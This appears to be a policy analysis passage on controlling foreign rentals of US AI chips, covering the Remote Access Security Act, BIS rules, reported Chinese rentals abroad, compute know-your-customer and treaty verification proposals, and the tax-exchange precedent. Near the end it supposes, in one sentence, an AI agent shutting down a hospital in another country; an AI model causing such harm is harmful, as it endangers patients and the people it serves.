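A court might have to decide whether BIS can regulate rentals. WilmerHale notes that the rule appears to extend BIS's authority to a service provided by foreigners, which the bureau had long treated as outside the EAR. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. BIS has firm authority over the chips, so it can most easily defend refusing to let exporters ship new ones to a data centre with too many Chinese tenants. Requiring operators to get a licence for chips already in their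 buildings is harder to defend. BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

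## The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would expressly give BIS the power over rentals that it claimed in its November 2026 rule. The bill, H.R. 2683, would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, reexports and transfers within a country, to remote access. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had apparently not passed it by early December.

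### The text of the bill

The text appears, with the House debate, in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Under its definition, remote access has five elements:

- a foreign person gets access to an item "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", which can be a chip, software or technology in any country;
- the access is through a network, "including the internet or a cloud computing service";
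- the person is somewhere other than where the item is;
- the access is on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis";
- the Secretary of Commerce finds that using the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy.

The last element, the Secretary's determination, decides how much the bill covers. Until the Secretary makes one, renting out a chip does not legally count as remote access, and the new powers do not apply. But the Secretary needs to find only a possible risk. The finding also concerns the use of the item rather than the identity of the tenant, so a single determination could cover a whole class of chips. The bill does not require Commerce to publish its evidence.

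The definition applies to foreigners of every nationality. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, said on the House floor that it covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau, but the text before the House contained no such list. Commerce could limit its rules to those countries, but the bill would also let it regulate remote access by a hospital in Oslo.

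Most of the rest of the bill adds remote access alongside exports throughout the 2018 statute. Commerce could require the tenant or the access provider to get a licence, and it could tell a particular company by letter that it needed one. The existing penalties would apply, including a civil fine of up to $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction and, for wilful violations, a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Commerce could also bar a violator from using controlled items remotely or providing access to them. The bill does not change the level of intent that prosecutors must prove, so a careless provider might face a civil fine but not prison.

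Under the 2018 statute, the President must apply controls regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction, and the bill extends this requirement to remote access. Controls on remote access would therefore apply to computing provided as part of an investment or shared between companies in the same group, as well as to ordinary rentals. Sharing within a group was one of the unclear cases in the 2024 cloud proposal.

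Commerce would have to keep the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee informed of planned rules. It would explain the security risk, how the rules would address it and how they might affect the economy. It would not need the committees' approval.

### Building a notification rule on it

The bill would not require anyone to report a tenant or create a licence requirement by itself. Latham & Watkins points out that BIS would first have to issue regulations specifying the items, the licence requirements and the policy for reviewing applications. Representative Gabe Amo told the House that the bill "demands that the administration act". His claim has some support, because under the 2018 statute the President "shall" control the activities it lists, and the bill adds remote access to the list. But the President would have nothing to control if the Secretary never made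 a determination.

Some supporters also want duties on providers. FDD Action, an advocacy group for a strong US foreign policy, endorsed the bill in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), which lists know-your-customer controls among the steps needed to close the gap. The bill would allow Commerce to impose these controls.

Commerce could set up tenancy notification with tools it already has. It could require a licence for remote access to advanced chips and create a License Exception for providers that file a notice first. BIS has used a similar exception, with 25 days' notice, for some less powerful chips bound for China.

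Suppose BIS set the trigger at 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s), the figure in its November rule. Before giving the Shanghai company access to 2,000 H100s in Malaysia, the Singaporean operator would send BIS the tenant's name, headquarters and ultimate parent, the site, the number of chips and the start date. If BIS did not object within 25 days, the rental could begin. If the operator filed nothing, it would be providing access without a licence and could face a penalty.

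This design would avoid several weaknesses of the 2024 proposal. The duty would attach to the chips, so it would bind a Singaporean operator as well as an American one. Operators would notify BIS before training started and would not have to work out what the tenant was doing. A reseller also provides access, so BIS could require each reseller in a chain to file its own notice.

Which countries to cover would be harder to settle. To require notices about tenants from every country, Commerce would have to argue that any foreigner's use of that many chips could pose a serious risk. A rule limited to China and a few other countries would be easier to defend, but other governments would learn little from it about their own companies.

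The bill also leaves open what BIS could do with the notices. It extends the confidentiality of licence applications to applications to provide remote access. That protection concerns public disclosure, so it would not clearly stop BIS from passing a name to Malaysia in confidence, but the bill would not require it to.

Another bill is meant to remove a separate obstacle for providers in the United States. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June. They said existing law, apparently the Stored Communications Act of 1986, prevents companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government. Their bill would allow but not require cloud providers to report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. Moolenaar also said that it would "require" providers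 to verify their users, which seems inconsistent with a voluntary scheme. H.R. 2683 does not mention customer records, so Commerce might need a change to the existing law before it could compel notices from American providers.

### Votes and status

The House passed an earlier version, H.R. 8152, in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0 the same month. The full House passed it 369 to 22 under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. All four members who spoke in the debate supported it, so the opponents gave no reasons there.

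Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025, with Tom Cotton and Chris Coons as cosponsors. According to Latham & Watkins, its text also names specific uses. One is training AI models that can help someone design or use weapons of mass destruction, and others involve models capable of offensive cyber operations or of surveillance that would undermine human rights.

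The Senate Banking Committee received the bill and had apparently not sent it to the full Senate by December 2026. In January 2026 the law firm Baker McKenzie thought it might pass by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress and start the process again.

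Some of its substance may become law sooner through the annual defence bill. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks got his bill on chip sales to China into the Senate version in July. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) reports that the House-passed version had no comparable provisions.

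Negotiators then revised the text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and on remote access to them. Eastland's early-December report, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, instead describes a block on sales of at least 18 months, with provisions on remote access that McCormick supports. On 3 December, before the final text was public, Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the measure.

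If that text is a simple ban, cloud providers would have to screen out Chinese AI companies but would not have to tell anyone about the tenants they turned away.

### Documented rentals abroad

Supporters argued in the House that companies barred from buying a chip should not be able to rent it. None of the speakers named a company that had done so. Details of such rentals come mostly from news reports.

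The best documented case is INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish article on the House vote, relays the Wall Street Journal's findings from autumn 2025. INF Tech reportedly rented servers in Indonesia with about 2,300 Nvidia chips, in a deal worth up to $100 million. The servers were 32 GB200 systems, which commonly hold 72 chips each, consistent with the reported total. The Indonesian operator bought them only after it had found its Chinese customer.

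Other reports give fewer details:

- Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, face claims that they trained their Qwen and Doubao models on Nvidia chips in rented Southeast Asian data centres, according to Telepolis. It gives no chip numbers.
- Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, reportedly ran chips for Alibaba in Johor. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) also describes Megaspeed as a supplier of computing power to Chinese companies from Southeast Asian data centres.
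- Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, the Trump administration alleged. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* adds that the company reportedly sought access through data centres in Europe too.
- ByteDance rented Nvidia chips from the American company Oracle for use in the United States, according to 2024 reports that ServerNews' *Безоблачно*, a Russian article, summarises.

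Together, these reports are good evidence that Chinese companies rent chips they could not import. They do not show how much computing power is involved, because only the INF Tech report includes a chip count. The US government has acted in one case. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. This is not clear official confirmation of the rentals, because a listing does not require proof of a violation and Megaspeed is also suspected of smuggling chips.

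The table compares what three rules would have revealed. The middle rule is the notice requirement described above, under which anyone providing access to US-controlled chips would notify BIS.

| Rental | 2024 cloud proposal | Notice to BIS above 12 million TPP | Host-state rule with the same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | No, unless the operator was reselling a US provider's capacity | Yes | Yes |
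| Alibaba and ByteDance, Southeast Asia | No, with the same exception | Very probably, given the size of such models | Very probably |
| Alibaba through Speedmatrix, Malaysia | No, with the same exception | If the rental was large enough and Speedmatrix named Alibaba | On the same conditions |
| Moonshot AI, East Asia | Unclear, because the provider is unnamed | If the rental was large enough | If the rental was large enough |
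| ByteDance at Oracle, United States | Only for a sufficiently large training run | If the rental was large enough | The United States is the host |

INF Tech's rental shows how much the choice of threshold matters. A GB200 chip has at least twice the TPP of an H100, so 2,300 of them provide more than 70 million TPP, about six times the trigger in the November rule. But at 40 percent of theoretical speed, they would need well over a year to perform 10^26 operations, so a rule requiring notice only for training runs of that size might never have applied.

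The operator found its customer before buying the chips, so a notice due when they signed the contract could have reached Washington and Jakarta before the hardware arrived. If INF Tech was the data centre's main user, the shipment needed a licence under BIS's new reading of its 2023 rule, and an early notice would have alerted BIS while it could still stop the shipment.

The Megaspeed case gives less support to the view that the main problem is a lack of information. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite the New York Times, Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Commerce listed the company about a year later. A notice naming Alibaba would have given the agents and the Malaysian government useful information, but the US government already suspected Megaspeed and was slow to act.

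### Lost business

The main commercial objection is that customers will avoid American technology if Washington can decide who may use it. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, makes this argument against the chip measures in the defence bill. He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls. He fears data-centre builders will do the same, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

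The satellite precedent is a fair warning, because satellite buyers had other suppliers and used them. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence because they cover sales inside China, where US rules restrict American chips, and show little about what an operator in Malaysia would buy. Chinese companies have been paying to use Nvidia chips abroad even though Beijing presses them to use domestic ones, which suggests they do not yet regard the domestic chips as equal. That could change within a few years.

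Supporters can also answer the narrower complaint that American cloud companies would lose customers to foreign ones. Under the 2024 proposal, a tenant could avoid giving its details by moving to a Singaporean provider, but H.R. 2683 would subject that provider to the same rules as an American one if it used US-controlled chips.

The amount of business at risk is unclear. NDTV Profit cites a JPMorgan report that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8 to 22 percent after US export controls took effect. But a billing address does not show where the chips went or who rented them.

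### Control over foreign data centres

The bill would let the United States regulate a contract between a Singaporean operator and a Chinese tenant for machines in Malaysia. JPMorgan expects that US authorities might have to make Asian cloud providers verify customers and obtain licences. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS could bring enforcement cases against non-US parties. An operator could also face new limits on chips it bought years earlier, when rentals were unrestricted, and have to break contracts that were lawful when signed.

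Baumgartner replied that if the United States can prohibit the export of a technology, it should be able to control remote use of it. Washington already claims authority over the resale of a chip in Malaysia, and operators know this when they buy. This is a reasonable answer for new purchases. For chips already installed, Congress could have exempted existing contracts or required a transition period. The bill does neither, though Commerce could do either.

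The reply also leaves out the host government's interest. Malaysia has told its data centres to comply with the November rule, but other governments may be less willing to let Washington license customers on their territory. If China claimed the same authority over its own chips abroad, an operator with both American and Chinese chips would have to answer to two foreign regulators, possibly about the same tenant.

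### Ordinary software

The bill covers any item under US export jurisdiction, although its supporters talk mainly about AI chips. Much American software is under that jurisdiction, even when exporting it requires no licence. Companies that sell software online rely on BIS's 2014 opinion that using a program remotely is not an export. Latham & Watkins says the new authority could extend to many more technologies than chips.

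Suppose an engineer in Brazil uses a US company's design program through a web browser. If the Secretary determined that use of the program could pose a serious risk, Commerce could require licences for all foreign users or only those in certain countries. The software company would have to find out where its customers were based and perhaps who owned them.

Baker McKenzie thinks the bill might not affect all online software and computing services, because it requires a determination. That is some protection, but it depends on each Secretary's restraint. The uses named in the Senate bill do not clearly limit its scope either, because they seem to be only examples of remote access. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by naming advanced chips in the definition, though it might then have to amend the law whenever another technology caused concern. The 2024 version also covered quantum computers.

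### Whether the bill is still needed

Some of the bill's supporters might now think that BIS has done what the bill was meant to do. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, Moolenaar, praised the November rule as an important step towards closing the gaps that China had been using.

The strongest reason to pass the bill anyway is legal certainty, because WilmerHale raised doubts about BIS's authority for the November rule. BIS argues that an operator changes the end use of its chips by taking on too many Chinese tenants. That argument would be harder to apply to a Saudi or Brazilian tenant whose use of the chips BIS does not prohibit, so without the bill or something like it, BIS would have a weaker legal basis for making foreign operators report such tenants.

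## Proposals for international notification and the tax-reporting precedent

None of the US rules and bills since 2021 would have required anyone to tell a foreign government about a cloud customer. Since 2023, researchers have suggested that governments share such information, usually as a later stage of a national scheme. Tax authorities already share information about bank accounts in a similar way, and their system also began with a law that the United States imposed on foreign companies.

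### Know-your-customer rules that cross borders

Three months before BIS published its 2024 cloud proposal, Egan and Heim (2023) recommended a much narrower scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. US cloud providers would identify only customers whose total use approached the amount needed to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Providers would check these customers' owners and directors, keep records, and report a customer to the Commerce Department only if it matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible signs of high risk included strong ties to a country of concern, an unclear source of funds, or a request for far more computing power than the leading models needed.

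Under Egan and Heim's proposal, other governments would have received nothing at first, but the two wanted the United States to persuade partners, especially European countries and Japan, to adopt matching rules, and later to help create an intergovernmental body like the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The G7 countries founded the FATF in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. Its members write its 40 recommendations into their own laws, and it publishes a list of countries that fall short.

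The FATF sets standards but does not pass bank customers' details from one country to another. Financial intelligence units, the national offices that receive banks' reports of suspicious activity, share those details through the Egmont Group, which had 166 members when Egan and Heim wrote. Egan and Heim said the new body they proposed could share information about risks and align standards, but they did not say whether it would handle customers' names.

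Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, came closer to proposing notification between states. They expected a US demand for reports on foreign customers to cause privacy disputes even with close allies, so they suggested agreements under which a provider would report to the government of the allied country where its customer is domiciled, in return for some exchange of information between the two governments.

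If a French developer rented a large cluster in Virginia, the 2024 BIS proposal would have required the American provider to report it to the US government. Under the agreement that Heim and colleagues describe, the provider would report it to the French government, which would share with the US government whatever the two had agreed to exchange. France could also regulate the developer directly, which the United States could not easily do. Heim and colleagues did not specify what information the governments would exchange. They proposed the idea only for allies, and the United States would be unlikely to accept a report to the Chinese government in place of one to BIS.

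They also considered a "club" in which countries could buy advanced chips only if they adopted oversight rules. They warned that this might hurt the US chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners led in chip design and manufacturing.

### Declarations under a future treaty

Since at least 2023, researchers have also studied how states could check each other's compliance with a treaty on advanced AI. In these proposals, reports usually go to an inspector, and they focus more on how the chips are used than on who rents them.

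*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear inspections. Organisations that own or use thousands of advanced chips would declare the clusters they own and what they do with them. A "Verifier", which could be a government body or an independent organisation, would check the declarations and look for undeclared clusters.

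The declarations of use would cover model weights, training data and code, which no company would willingly show a foreign government. Under the proposal, the Verifier would therefore use secure hardware that runs agreed tests on the confidential material and releases little more than the result. Another state might learn that a training run in Malaysia had passed its tests, but nothing else about the model.

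Baker and colleagues also warn that a country outside the treaty could rent chips to a member that wanted to break the rules, so they suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI chips in cooperative countries. They would also have cloud providers and host governments report violations, since either may notice one before an international inspector does. Failure to report a violation could be a sign that the provider or government was complicit.

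Other proposals are similar but focus less on renting computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers self-reporting and ways to locate computing power and check that nobody is using known chips for a large training run. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international agreements. Five included reports on how computing power is used, but only two included customer checks by compute providers. One of the eight, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement. It is a draft treaty under which a coalition of states would track chips, monitor their use and limit the scale of training.

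The lack of interest in tenants makes sense if inspectors can see what every large cluster is doing, but no such inspection system exists. Baker and colleagues say many of the technologies they describe are still unbuilt or untested. Until those technologies are ready, a customer's name and rental size are among the few facts a government can realistically get.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, looked for methods that could be ready in about a year. One is an audit of the computing capacity that a cloud provider supplies to its customers. Providers would report each customer's operations to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald rated the audit moderately effective and relatively invasive. They proposed it for US export controls but thought their methods could also help monitor international agreements.

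| Proposal | Who reports | To whom | What other states would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | US cloud providers, about high-risk large customers | US Commerce Department | Nothing at first, and later perhaps information about risks |
| Heim and colleagues | Cloud providers, about large customers | The allied government where the customer is domiciled | Whatever the two governments agreed to exchange |
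| Baker and colleagues | Owners and users of large clusters | A treaty Verifier | Mainly whether the use complied |
| Avellar and Grunewald | Cloud providers, about each customer's use | BIS or an accredited auditor | Nothing, unless a later agreement required it |

### The developer's own notice in the EU

The European Union has had a notification duty since August 2025, but it falls on the company that develops the model. Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The Act calls the developer the model's "provider", a word that usually means the cloud company in discussions of renting computing power.

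The developer has to count all the training operations for a model, wherever the chips are. It can add up its own use even if it rents from ten companies in ten countries, so no government has to collect or exchange cloud records. A developer in Shanghai or California has the same duty as one in Paris if it puts the model on the EU market.

However, the Commission depends on the developer for this information. The Act does not make cloud companies file reports that officials could compare with the developer's figures. It also does not cover a model that never reaches the EU market, such as one that a foreign army keeps for itself. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, so other governments can learn that a model exists, but the list need not show where the developer trained it or whose chips it rented.

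A cloud company's report and a developer's notice could be checked against each other. The cloud company knows how many chips it supplied but may not know what they were for. The developer does know, but may have reasons to understate what it trained.

### What exchange would add

Suppose a developer rents 15,000 Nvidia H100s in one country, 15,000 in a second and 10,000 in a third, all for 90 days. At 40 percent of an H100's theoretical speed of about 10^15 operations per second, the operations in either of the larger rentals come to:

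15,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 4.7 × 10^25

| Rental | H100s | Operations in 90 days | Share of a 10^26 trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 15,000 | 4.7 × 10^25 | 47% |
| Country B | 15,000 | 4.7 × 10^25 | 47% |
| Country C | 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 31% |
| Total | 40,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 124% |

Each rental uses well under 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's AI order, but together they exceed it. No host government could learn this from its own cloud companies alone.

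The companies could not know it either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that billing records and customer checks work within one provider but do not add up a customer's use across several. Heim and colleagues likewise say that a provider can fairly easily spot a run spread over its own data centres, but not one that a customer has divided between competitors.

If each country collected reports only on rentals above 10^26 operations, the three governments would have nothing to exchange. Egan and Heim suggested that providers set internal warnings at 50 and 80 percent of a threshold, but none of these rentals would trigger one, since even the larger ones reach only 47 percent. To cover all three, countries would have to lower the reporting threshold to about 3 × 10^25 operations. That would still exclude nearly all cloud customers, because even the smallest of the three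 rentals costs about $43 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

The reports would also have to identify the customer in the same way. The developer might sign through a different subsidiary in each country, and three unfamiliar company names would not reveal that they had the same owner. Each host would need to record the ultimate parent, preferably with a common identifier such as a company registration number.

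Heim and colleagues thought that a well-chosen threshold would itself discourage customers from splitting their runs. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is slightly above the computing used for the largest existing models, a developer of the next generation would have to split its run among more than ten large providers to stay below it with each. The argument works for a run of 10^27 operations but not for one of 1.2 × 10^26, which a developer could split among three providers.

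### A reason to ask

Although the developer used 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, it did not necessarily train a model of that size. It might have trained three separate models, or trained one in country A and used the chips in B and C to answer customers' questions. Egan and Heim point out that a developer's total use can be two to four times what its final training run needs, because the developer also runs experiments and trial versions. On that basis, the final run might have used only 3 to 6 × 10^25 operations.

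The utilisation figure is also a guess. If the chips ran at 20 percent of their theoretical speed, the total would be 6 × 10^25, below the trigger.

Training one model in three countries is also technically awkward, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates over links much slower than those inside a data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that newer methods, which exchange updates less often, make it significantly easier to split a run between cloud providers, but it is more cautious about whether anyone will try. A developer could also train a model in stages, copying the weights from one country to the next.

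The three governments can still use the total to work out which developer to question and what to ask. Cloud companies often measure the data that enters and leaves their clusters. If their records showed large, regular flows between the three sites at matching times, a single training run would be much more likely. The developer could also explain what it had been doing and support its account with training records.

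Under BIS's November 2026 rule, each of these rentals would already need a licence if the developer's headquarters were in China, because 760 H100s are enough to trigger the requirement. If the developer were Brazilian or Indian, the rule would not apply, and only some form of information exchange would reveal the total.

### From an American tax law to a common standard

In 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) to find Americans who hid money in foreign banks. Foreign banks had to identify their American customers and report the accounts, including their balances and income, to the Internal Revenue Service. If a bank refused, Americans had to withhold 30 percent of the interest, dividends and certain other income they paid it, a loss few large banks could afford.

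Many banks could not legally comply because of secrecy or data-protection laws in their own countries. In February 2012, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom announced with the US Treasury that they would look for an arrangement between governments. The Treasury published a model agreement that July, and the United Kingdom signed the first agreement in September.

These agreements came in two main forms. Under Model 1, banks report to their own tax authority under national law, and that authority forwards the data to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Under Model 2, which Switzerland chose, the government directs its banks to report directly to the IRS. More than 100 jurisdictions made one of these agreements.

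Once a government had passed laws to collect this information for the United States, it could collect the same information for other countries at little extra cost. The five European governments agreed in 2013 to exchange account data among themselves, and the G20 backed automatic exchange as a global standard. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published the Common Reporting Standard in 2014, and in October of that year 51 jurisdictions signed an agreement to apply it. The first exchanges began in September 2017, seven years after FATCA became law. More than 100 jurisdictions now take part.

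Under the Common Reporting Standard, a bank determines where each customer is resident for tax. If the customer is a company that mainly holds investments, the bank also identifies the people who control it. Each year the bank reports foreign residents' accounts to its own tax authority, which sends the details to the countries where the customers are resident. Two countries exchange data only if both have the necessary laws and confidentiality safeguards and have chosen each other as partners.

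The United States did not join. It relies on its FATCA agreements, and in the reciprocal ones it sends its partners less than it receives. It reports some of the interest and dividends that their residents earn, but not account balances or the people who control companies. In those agreements, the US government said it would work towards equivalent exchange, but Congress has not passed the necessary legislation.

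### Where the tax comparison holds

FATCA worked because foreign banks needed access to American financial markets. Data-centre operators need American chips in much the same way, and the November 2026 rule uses this dependence to press them to disclose their tenants to chip sellers.

Malaysia plans to require disclosure of customer information, which could lead to an arrangement like the early FATCA agreements. If its ministry collected tenants' names under Malaysian law and sent them to Washington, the arrangement would resemble a Model 1 agreement. So far, Malaysia has offered only to answer US questions.

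Leverage from chips may not last as long. A bank that stops reporting starts losing money at once because payments from the United States flow every day, and a large bank has no substitute for the US financial market. An operator that stops reporting keeps the chips it already has and may find another supplier, such as Huawei.

The two systems also differ in who wants the information. FATCA tells the United States about its own taxpayers, and the Common Reporting Standard tells each country about its own residents. The receiving government has an obvious claim on those people, and the sending government usually has no reason to object. A cloud system built this way would tell Kenya when a Kenyan bank rented computing power in Abu Dhabi, and China when a Shanghai company rented chips in Malaysia.

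The US rules serve a different purpose. BIS wants host countries to tell it about other countries' companies, especially Chinese ones, partly because it fears that Beijing might support what they do. The developer's home government could easily add up the three rentals in the example if each host reported to it. But if the hosts were worried about that government, they would have to share the reports among themselves, and the tax system has no routine equivalent for that.

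Reciprocity would matter more than it did in tax reporting. The Common Reporting Standard works without the United States, though the US absence leaves a large gap. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, most of them owned by American technology companies. If country A in the example were the United States and sent no reports, the other two governments would count only 7.8 × 10^25 operations and see no reason to ask.

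Tax exchange also built on existing institutions. Every country involved had a tax authority, banks had been identifying customers for decades, and a convention on mutual assistance in tax matters dated from 1988. Few governments have an office that collects information about cloud tenants, and BIS never finalized the rule that would have given it that role. Even banks were slow to comply. Egan and Heim recall that American banks largely ignored their first reporting duties, which began in the early 1970s, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

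The tax timetable would be too slow for training runs. Countries exchange account data once a year, normally by the end of September for the previous calendar year. A tax authority can still collect what someone owes years later, but a 90-day rental that began in January would end well before a report arrived. An annual exchange could help a government understand what developers had done, but to act during a run, it would need a notice when the customer signed the contract or soon afterwards.

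### Privacy and blocking laws

A treaty could solve some of the legal problems that the 2024 proposal left open. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, a foreign authority's demand for personal data is not by itself a legal reason to hand the data over unless it rests on an international agreement. The FATCA agreements gave what had been an American demand a basis in other countries' national law, and a cloud agreement could do the same.

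An agreement would not end the disputes. Heim and colleagues note that the European Court of Justice struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, Safe Harbor and the Privacy Shield. Belgium's data-protection authority ruled in 2023 that the country's FATCA transfers broke the GDPR, and the ruling led to further litigation. A report containing only a company's name, its parent, the number of chips and the dates would avoid most of these disputes, but would give up some of the value of checking beneficial owners.

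China also has laws meant to stop companies from obeying foreign ones. Rules that the Ministry of Commerce issued in 2021 let it forbid compliance with a foreign law that it finds improperly restricts Chinese companies' dealings with other countries. Beijing might use these rules against a Chinese cloud company in Malaysia that answered an American questionnaire. It would find it harder to object if the Malaysian government asked every company in the country the same questions under Malaysian law.

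### Secrets that a report could reveal

Even a short report can be commercially valuable. A rival that knew when a developer had rented 40,000 chips could estimate the size and release date of the developer's next model. The concern is greater when the receiving government owns or supports a competing AI company.

Encryption can hide part of this. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, which lets two parties find the entries their lists share without seeing the rest of each other's list. Three host governments could compare tenants this way and learn only which customers they had in common. Related methods can add up the operations for each match. Each list must record a customer's identity identically, though, and a developer that used unrelated front companies would not match.

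Egan and Heim proposed the method for cloud companies because US competition law might prevent rivals from sharing customer information directly. They were somewhat encouraged by a statement from US authorities that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Competition law would probably be less of an obstacle if the companies reported to governments and the governments compared the reports.

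Besides losing sales, a government might reasonably fear that any list of foreign tenants would reach a rival state's intelligence services. Heim and colleagues cite China's 2017 intelligence law, which obliges citizens and companies to help the country's intelligence services when told to, and US surveillance orders that gave the government access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022.

Baker and colleagues think that states could share information about who owns large clusters more easily than information about how they are used. A list of data centres might help an enemy choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A rental report falls between ownership and use, because it shows who is using a cluster without revealing the model.

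Harack (2026) is more optimistic in *AI Verification*, arguing that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Such tools would not settle how much to tell another government about a tenant that had broken no rule.

### Would the United States report its tenants?

The US government has given little sign that it would send other governments the names of foreigners who rent chips in the United States. It does not systematically collect those names, and its position in tax exchange suggests that it is comfortable receiving more information than it provides.

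An exchange modelled on the Common Reporting Standard would require less disclosure from the United States than it might seem, because countries report only on foreign residents. American developers that train at home would not be reported. But this would make the arrangement look unfair to China and perhaps to others, since Chinese companies that rented computing power abroad because they could not buy chips would be reported, while the largest American training runs would not.

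The United States could first offer allies the kind of agreement that Heim and colleagues describe. France, for example, would receive reports on French companies using data centers in Virginia, and the United States would receive reports on American companies using data centers in France. Neither government would have to tell a rival about its own developers. But the exchange would reveal little about Chinese customers of data centers in Southeast Asia, so the United States would have less reason to want it.

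### The US–China dialogue and other forums

No intergovernmental forum appears to have taken up exchanging information about cloud tenants in 2026. The most obvious candidate is the dialogue that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to at their September summit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which provide for talks on risks and benefits and a separate channel for AI incidents. Neither passage mentions cloud customers or computing power.

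Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in November, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He said that the US and China should each be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing models before release and keeping humans in control. The reported remarks did not mention foreign cloud customers.

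An incident channel would need some of the same groundwork as tenancy notification. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thinks the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

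Governments can more easily share information about an AI incident than about a chip rental. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital in the other country, both governments know that something has gone wrong and want to stop it from escalating. A rental of 15,000 chips may be ordinary, and the host government would be volunteering information about a paying customer. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.
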